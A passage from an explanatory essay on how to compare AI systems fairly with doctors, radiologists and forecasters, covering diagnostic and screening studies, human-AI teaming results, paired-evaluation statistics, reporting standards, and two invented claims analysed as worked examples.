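The model's lead was largest at triage, when the notes contained the least information. At admission, the model was only two patients ahead of the better doctor, who was seven ahead of the other. Two doctors are too few to show how a typical doctor would perform, and a different pair might have narrowed or widened the gap.

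All 76 patients seem to have reached the admission stage, so the sample apparently contains nobody who was sent home. These cases are much closer to ordinary medicine than a journal's puzzle cases, but they can't show how often the model would have needlessly alarmed someone with a minor complaint such as indigestion.

The 2024 version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used "superhuman" for the results of every experiment. The version in *Science* makes the weaker claim that the model outperformed the physicians, although the figures had barely changed.

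Even the milder wording is easy to read too much into. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release saying that the AI had beaten doctors in "emergency room decisions". The task was to write a second opinion from text. Brodeur and colleagues similarly note that emergency decisions are often about who needs treatment first and where to send them. In a separate experiment on 18 teaching cases, they measured how many of the dangerous "cannot-miss" diagnoses the model and the doctors listed at triage. The model listed most of them but wasn't significantly better than the doctors. This may be the comparison that matters most in an emergency.

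The study probably understates what AI can do now, because OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and far stronger models exist today. But newer models that read the same notes would still lack any information the notes leave out.

### A chatbot before the appointment

Google's medical chatbot AMIE gathers information from patients itself. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic typed their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a doctor watched the chat for safety. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the medical records of the 98 who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases, and its first choice was correct in 55.

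Doctors who didn't know the source then rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses and its treatment plans against those of the clinic's own staff. The ratings did not differ significantly on the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but the staff's plans were rated significantly more practical and cost-effective.

The clinic's staff received AMIE's transcript and its list of diagnoses before the appointment, so AMIE may have influenced their diagnoses. However, 16 of the 60 who returned a survey said they hadn't had a chance to read the material. The staff also had the advantage of being able to examine the patient. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the answer counted as correct was often a clinician's conclusion.

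Unlike Microsoft's study, which favored hard cases, this one left out many of the harder patients. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and the 100 patients who took part were younger than usual, had a single complaint that wasn't an emergency, and could use a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers also excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. AMIE could do worse on the patients they left out.

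### A randomised trial of 106,000 women

None of these studies can show whether patients do better when their doctors use AI, because none assigned some patients to care without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that included such a group. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two and helped them find suspicious areas.

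| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The participants were ordinary women attending screening, and fewer than 1% of them had cancer, so enrichment isn't a problem here. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group, with roughly 790 false alarms in each. A woman called back for more tests therefore had about a 30% chance of having cancer with AI support and a 25% chance without it.

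If the two methods were equally good, a difference in sensitivity at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but the difference probably overstates the benefit to patients. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet the AI group ended up with about 65 more diagnoses in total. Screening with AI found nearly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up between screenings. Many of the extra cancers must be ones that would not have become apparent within two years. Finding them early could save lives, or it could mean treating some women for tumours that would never have harmed them. The trial's results so far can't distinguish between these possibilities.

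The main outcome was the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings. The trial was designed to show only that AI support was not much worse than the control, which the researchers defined in advance as a rate no more than 20% higher. The rate with AI support was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end of that interval is just under the 20% limit, so AI support narrowly met the condition, but the data don't establish that it reduced these cancers.

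In the trial, radiologists working with this AI system found a larger share of cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, with no more false alarms and less reading. A radiologist read every scan, and the trial didn't test the AI on its own, so the 80.5% is not the AI's score and doesn't support Hinton's prediction that AI would outperform radiologists. The trial also doesn't show that the AI needs the radiologist, because no group went without one.

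### When people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tests the seemingly obvious idea that a person working with an AI system, such as a doctor, should do better than either alone. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

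The combination of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, where g, like d, expresses the difference in standard deviations). But it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

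For example, two tasks in one of the experiments produced opposite results, even though the AI's accuracy, the kind of participants and the screen layout were the same.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. People who can hardly tell fake reviews from real ones, for example, also can't tell when the AI's suggestion is wrong. As in Meehl's broken-leg example, the person making the final decision helps only if she overrules the machine in the right cases. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations they studied. Showing people the AI's confidence or its explanations made no significant difference on average.

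These results predate most of today's systems and cover tasks that researchers found convenient to study. But if the pattern holds, it will matter more as AI improves, because the AI will be the stronger partner in more tasks.

The experiments that Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues used for comparison suggest two ways doctors can fail to benefit from good AI advice. On five cases about treatment, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 41%, GPT-4 alone had 42%, and doctors with ordinary resources had 34%. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, another of the Science Media Centre's experts, thought this suggested that doctors may defer to the AI without thinking. But on six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors using it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. Those doctors hardly used GPT-4's better answers, which looks more like the distrust of algorithms that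 Dietvorst and colleagues measured. Both explanations are tentative because there were so few cases.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured reliance directly. In the study, 46 doctors made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions with a language model's help. The researchers didn't tell them that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The model made the doctors more accurate overall, but it also led them to accept some of its mistakes. Relying on the model can still be reasonable. It was right on about 86% of the questions from which the researchers drew the test, so a doctor who would get 70% right alone would do better by accepting every answer. She would do better still if she could spot the errors, but people in Vaccaro's weaker groups seemed to lack that skill.

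Another approach is to have people and AI vote together, with no one having the final say. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people with AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because people and AI make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two AI models each answer yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy and their errors are unrelated. Both are right 64% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time, and they disagree 32% of the time. Settling the disagreements by coin flip gives 80% accuracy overall. Adding the vote of a doctor who is right only 70% of the time, and whose errors are also unrelated to theirs, raises it to 86.4%. So a doctor who is less accurate than the AI can still improve the result if she judges independently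 and has only one of the three votes. If all three tend to make the same mistakes, most of the gain disappears.

This appears to conflict with Vaccaro's average, but in most of Vaccaro's experiments one person saw the AI's answer and then decided, whereas the Max Planck groups pooled several separate opinions. Pooling opinions is also easier for written cases than for real patients, who can't wait while answers from several doctors and models are combined.

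Researchers are now running trials that randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a preregistered trial that recruited doctors through social media. Its sample size calculation called for 35 doctors in each group to detect a difference of 16 percentage points. Detecting a difference of eight points would take about 140 in each group. A benefit of that size would matter a great deal to patients with a rare disease, but a trial with 35 in each group would probably miss it.

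## Rules for a fair comparison, applied to a sample claim

A few decisions, most of them made before the first forecast, would have prevented most of the errors described so far. The rules below are in the order an organiser would apply them. They assume a forecasting contest but, with small changes, also suit diagnoses and other expert judgments.

### The rules in order

Before the test, the organiser should:

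1. Define the population of cases and how the test questions will come from it. Otherwise someone can report only the questions that went well.
2. Write resolution criteria for every question. Without them, forecasters can argue a failed prediction into a near miss.
3. Choose one proper score as the main result. Otherwise someone can pick the score that suits their side.
4. Choose a baseline, such as the base rate or the market price on the day forecasts are due. Without one, a system that knows only how rare the events are can look skilled.
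5. Decide how small a lead would matter, and calculate how many questions it takes to detect one. A test with too few questions will usually miss a real lead, and any lead it does detect will probably be exaggerated.
6. Register every entrant, human or machine. This stops a developer from entering ten versions of a system and announcing only the luckiest.

During the test, the organiser should:

7. Record each forecast with a time stamp before anyone knows the outcome. This rules out both leakage and faulty memory.
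8. Give all entrants the same cases. Otherwise the side with the easier questions will seem more accurate.
9. Give both sides the same access to news, data and market prices, and hide their forecasts from each other. Otherwise the result may show only who saw more or who copied.
10. State how often entrants may update, and whether the people may use AI. Otherwise a fresh forecast may compete with a stale one, or an AI system with people who are repeating another AI's answer.

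Afterwards, the organiser should:

11. Publish every forecast from every entrant. This lets outsiders notice missing questions and recalculate the scores.
12. Report the average difference between the two sides on the same questions, with a 95% interval. Without the interval, readers can't tell a real lead from luck.
13. Report each type of question separately. A large lead on one type can hide a loss on another.
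14. Have someone with no stake in the result resolve and score the questions. An interested scorer may settle doubtful cases in their own favour.

These rules are practical. The US National Hurricane Center follows most of them every year, although it scores its own forecasts. Most of the rules require only some planning. The main expense is writing enough questions and paying experts to answer all of them.

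### Differences on the same questions

When an AI system and an expert answer the same questions, a surprising outcome hurts both their scores. Subtracting one score from the other on each question removes much of that shared bad luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out how much this helps in comparing two language models, and the formula is the same for a model and a person. If each side's scores have a standard deviation of σ and the two sides' scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average difference over n questions (its squared standard error) is

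2σ²(1 − ρ) / n.

If the two sides' scores have a correlation of 0.8, a paired comparison needs only a fifth as many questions as it would if the scores were unrelated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired analysis for general use.

People who plan such tests can easily leave out the 2 in the formula. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common shortcut of multiplying a sample-size calculator's answer by 1 − ρ. This gives half the right number when the calculator accounts for the variation in only one side's scores. In the paper's example, the test needed about 1,028 questions, but the shortcut gave half that with three of the five tools examined.

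Treating related questions as independent causes a bigger error. Miller found that doing this on a reading test with many questions per passage made the estimated standard error about a third of its true size. Reducing the true standard error to that estimate would take about nine times as many questions. The 16 Senate races were also related, because one national wave affected them all.

### What published standards require

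*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends that researchers comparing people with machine learning systems allow for the different abilities of the two sides, match the test cases, and follow normal practice in psychology. Such practice includes a trial run, a suitable number of participants from outside the research team, and a report of how much the participants varied. One claim that an image classifier beat humans was based on the performance of a single person.

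Many benchmark designers leave out basic information about human performance. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers that introduced tests in which a model answers questions about images. Of these, 52 reported no human score, and another 28 reported one without saying how many people it was based on.

Kang and colleagues then tested how much the missing details matter, using 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks and 153 participants. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards got 67% right. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81% right. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first group and only six beat the second, so seven models outperformed people only when the people had a brief look and read the question afterwards.

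*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, also covers uncertainty, the number of test runs, and the results that would prove a developer's conclusions wrong. Under the standard, developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. But the standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet it by honestly describing a poor test.

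Medicine has a stricter tradition. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) consulted more than 240 people to adapt an existing guideline to AI for *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has items on the planned sample size and the reason for it, registration, the role of funders, commercial interests, and whether outsiders can audit the system's stored outputs. Researchers should also publish the full table of test results against true diagnoses, as Köppen wanted for Finley's tornado forecasts. They should say whether the disease is as common in their data as among the patients the system is meant for.

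None of the 40 numbered items covers a comparison with doctors. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the project's plan, explains that such studies compare a test with a reference standard, the accepted way of establishing who has the disease. Researchers could therefore follow the whole guideline without providing evidence that AI beats doctors. Someone planning a comparison with experts also needs something like Cowley and colleagues' framework.

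These standards all recommend describing the cases and stating the uncertainty, and those that cover human baselines also recommend describing the people tested. Recommendations conflict over which people to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, instead uses 24 specialists who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Oxford. The first sample suits a claim of "human-level" performance and the second a claim of "expert-level" performance, but readers can't tell which kind of group was tested from a headline that just says "humans". *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) adds that AI researchers often test whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students and collaborators, who represent neither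 group.

Cowley and colleagues suggest that researchers may leave out cases that are too difficult or frustrating for people, because participants who give up produce bad data. This is sensible in a study of how people see, but in a comparison of accuracy, removing cases that people find hard creates a selection effect in favour of the experts. An organiser who wants to drop such cases should do so before either side has answered, and should narrow the claim to the cases that remain.

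### Good Judgment's proposed contest

In July 2026, Good Judgment ended its reply to the claim of parity by proposing a new contest and asking for participants. People and AI systems would update their forecasts continuously as news arrived. Public and private decision-makers would nominate questions with different formats and time horizons. An open dashboard would show everyone's forecasts and track who was most accurate. Hatch also says the leading AI labs have not responded to an open invitation. No lab or benchmark organiser seems to have accepted in public by early December.

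The contest would replace the 2024 human baseline with current forecasts and let superforecasters work as they usually do. But the proposal doesn't specify the score, the baseline, the number of questions or who would resolve them. Good Judgment would be a contestant, so someone else should run it.

The open dashboard also needs a change. If entrants can see one another's current forecasts, a bot can submit the superforecasters' latest number soon after it appears and score almost as well as they do. A superforecaster could copy the best bot in the same way. The organiser could prevent this by publishing forecasts after a delay, or only once a question has closed.

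Two existing contests come close to a proper comparison. ForecastBench has accepted outside systems since October 2025, and its entrants include xAI, Cassi, Lightning Rod and Mantic (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*), but its human forecasts are old. Metaculus has current human forecasts, but they come from its own Pros and cover short-term questions. The easiest solution might be for Good Judgment to enter a team in the Metaculus contest, so that superforecasters, Pros and bots would answer the same hundred or so questions each season. This wouldn't provide the long-range questions from decision-makers that the company wants, but it would resolve part of the dispute within months.

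According to a caption in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. In July, Alexander had reported on Astral Codex Ten that Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, so the result surprised people who follow these contests closely. But the win is weak evidence of skill, as any single placing in the cup would be.

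### Choices the rules don't settle

An organiser has to name the experts, but whether to compare the AI with one expert or a team depends on what the reader would otherwise use. A small charity that would have asked one consultant needs to know whether the AI beats one consultant, while a ministry that can hire a team of superforecasters needs the harder comparison with that team. For the general claim that AI outperforms experts, the group's median is a better benchmark than a single expert, because anyone who has ten experts' forecasts can easily calculate it.

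*TasteVal* uses a third option, the best human attempt on each task, with at least two experts attempting each one. Nobody can know beforehand whose attempt will be best. If two equally good experts try a task, the better result will typically be about 0.56 standard deviations above their average by luck alone. Beating this baseline is therefore impressive, but an AI system that loses to it may still be better than a typical expert.

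Equal time is hard to define when an AI works much faster than people. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander got a forecast from an AI system in five minutes for $8, and he guessed that a human team would need weeks and tens of thousands of dollars. Giving the people only five minutes would be silly. With $20,000, the AI could make 2,500 forecasts of the same question, but averaging more than a few dozen would probably add little.

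*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which recommends ways to compare human-led engineering work with AI agents, warns that "equal wall-clock budgets are not equal resource budgets". It lists workers, software licences, computing and human attention among the costs to count. It also advises against removing ordinary tools from the human-led workflow to make the AI workflow look better. For most buyers, the most useful result is probably each side's accuracy at its normal budget, with the cost beside it. A single figure for accuracy per dollar would nearly always favour the AI and would be little help to someone making one important decision.

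A fair comparison also accounts for preparation, since a language model has read much of the published research before the task begins. *TasteVal* allowed for this by paying each expert to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, which seems fair to people who know a subject but haven't looked at it lately.

The most awkward choice is whether to let the experts use AI. *TasteVal* banned its experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, although both sides used the same AI coding assistant to run the experiments. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* would give people and AI systems the same access to outside tools. Good Judgment says it uses AI throughout its work, from writing questions to writing reports, and always keeps people involved in its forecasts for clients. Testing superforecasters without AI would therefore measure a service that clients can no longer buy,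 but if they used AI, the test couldn't show how much of their accuracy was their own.

With enough experts, an organiser can avoid choosing between allowing and banning AI by randomly assigning half to work with it and half without, and entering the AI system alone as a third competitor. A ban is easy to enforce for a few hours in one room, as with the Warsaw doctors, but not for forecasters working at home for three weeks. For long contests, it may be more honest to allow AI, ask everyone what they used, and call the result "experts with AI".

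### An invented claim for an AI system

The two claims in the rest of this section are invented. A company announces, "Our system beat nine of ten experts on 40 questions." In its data, the system's average Brier score on those questions was 0.190 and the average expert's was 0.200, so the system led by 0.010. The difference between the two had a standard deviation of 0.12 across questions.

An auditor who starts with the full set of questions finds that the company asked 120 and reported 40. If the system did worse than the experts by an average of just 0.005 on the other 80, its overall lead is zero. The company may have had a reason, such as reporting only the economic questions. But if it had three groups of 40 questions and reported the best, that group would show a lead of 0.010 or more about 66% of the time, even if the system was exactly as good as the experts.

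Suppose instead that the 40 questions were a fair sample. The standard error of the lead is

0.12 / √40 ≈ 0.019,

which is almost twice the lead itself. The 95% interval runs from about 0.028 behind the experts to 0.048 ahead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.010, the company would have needed

((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.12 / 0.010)² ≈ 1,130 questions.

Even the full 120 are only about a tenth of that. If the questions came in related groups, the company would need more still.

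Like a lead of half a standard error, beating nine of ten experts could plausibly be luck. If all eleven forecasters were equally good, the system would come first or second, and so beat at least nine experts, 2 times in 11, or 18% of the time. A fair coin lands heads at least nine times out of ten only about 1% of the time, but the ten comparisons aren't independent like coin flips. The system made one set of forecasts, so if it was lucky on those 40 questions, it was lucky against all ten experts at once.

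The company also compared its system with the experts individually, never as a group. For any question, the average of the experts' Brier scores equals the Brier score of their average forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose three experts say 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. Their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09, and the difference, 0.027, is the variance.

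If the company's ten experts typically differed from their average forecast by 15 percentage points (a variance of 0.0225), that average would have scored 0.1775, better than the system's 0.190. The experts' median forecast usually scores about the same as their average, so it would probably beat the system too. The system keeps its lead over the average forecast only if the experts typically differed from that average by less than 10 points.

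The claim has no baseline either. If market prices on the same questions scored 0.170, a customer would do better to rely on them than on the system or the experts.

The data show only that the system scored slightly better than the average expert on 40 of 120 questions, by a margin that could easily be luck. The company could improve its evidence by publishing its results on the other 80 questions and the experts' median. If it refuses, readers should suspect that the missing results are worse.

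### An invented claim against AI systems

A sceptic replies: "AI can't forecast. It gave a 5% chance to the coup, the merger and the minister's resignation, and all three happened."

Here too, the first thing to ask for is the full set of cases. Suppose the system had given a 5% chance to 60 events over the year. If it was perfectly calibrated, we would expect three of them to happen. Three or more would happen in about 58% of such years, so the failures are no evidence against the system.

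The sceptic gives no expert forecasts for the same events. Suppose an expert had given all 60 events a 20% chance.

| | Brier score, the three events that happened | Brier score, all 60 events |
|---|---|---|
| AI system (always 5%) | 0.90 | 0.048 |
| Expert (always 20%) | 0.64 | 0.070 |

The expert looks better on the three events the sceptic picked, but the expert's error over the year is almost 50% larger. This is another example of the forecaster's dilemma.

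The size of the record matters a great deal, though. If the system had given a 5% chance to only 20 events, three or more of them would happen in about 8% of years even if its forecasts were accurate. Seeing three or more would be reason enough to check the next 20 such forecasts, which the sceptic should name in advance.

The sceptic also wrote "AI", though the evidence may concern only one system, or one failure from each of three systems. The bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest alone could have submitted up to about 51,000 forecasts. Among that many, anyone could find three terrible forecasts or three brilliant ones, depending on which opinion they wanted to support.

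If the system's owner has never published its forecasts, nobody can tell whether the three failures came from 20 forecasts or 60. The sceptic's claim would still be unsupported. A better complaint would be that the owner is asking people to trust a forecaster whose record they can't see.
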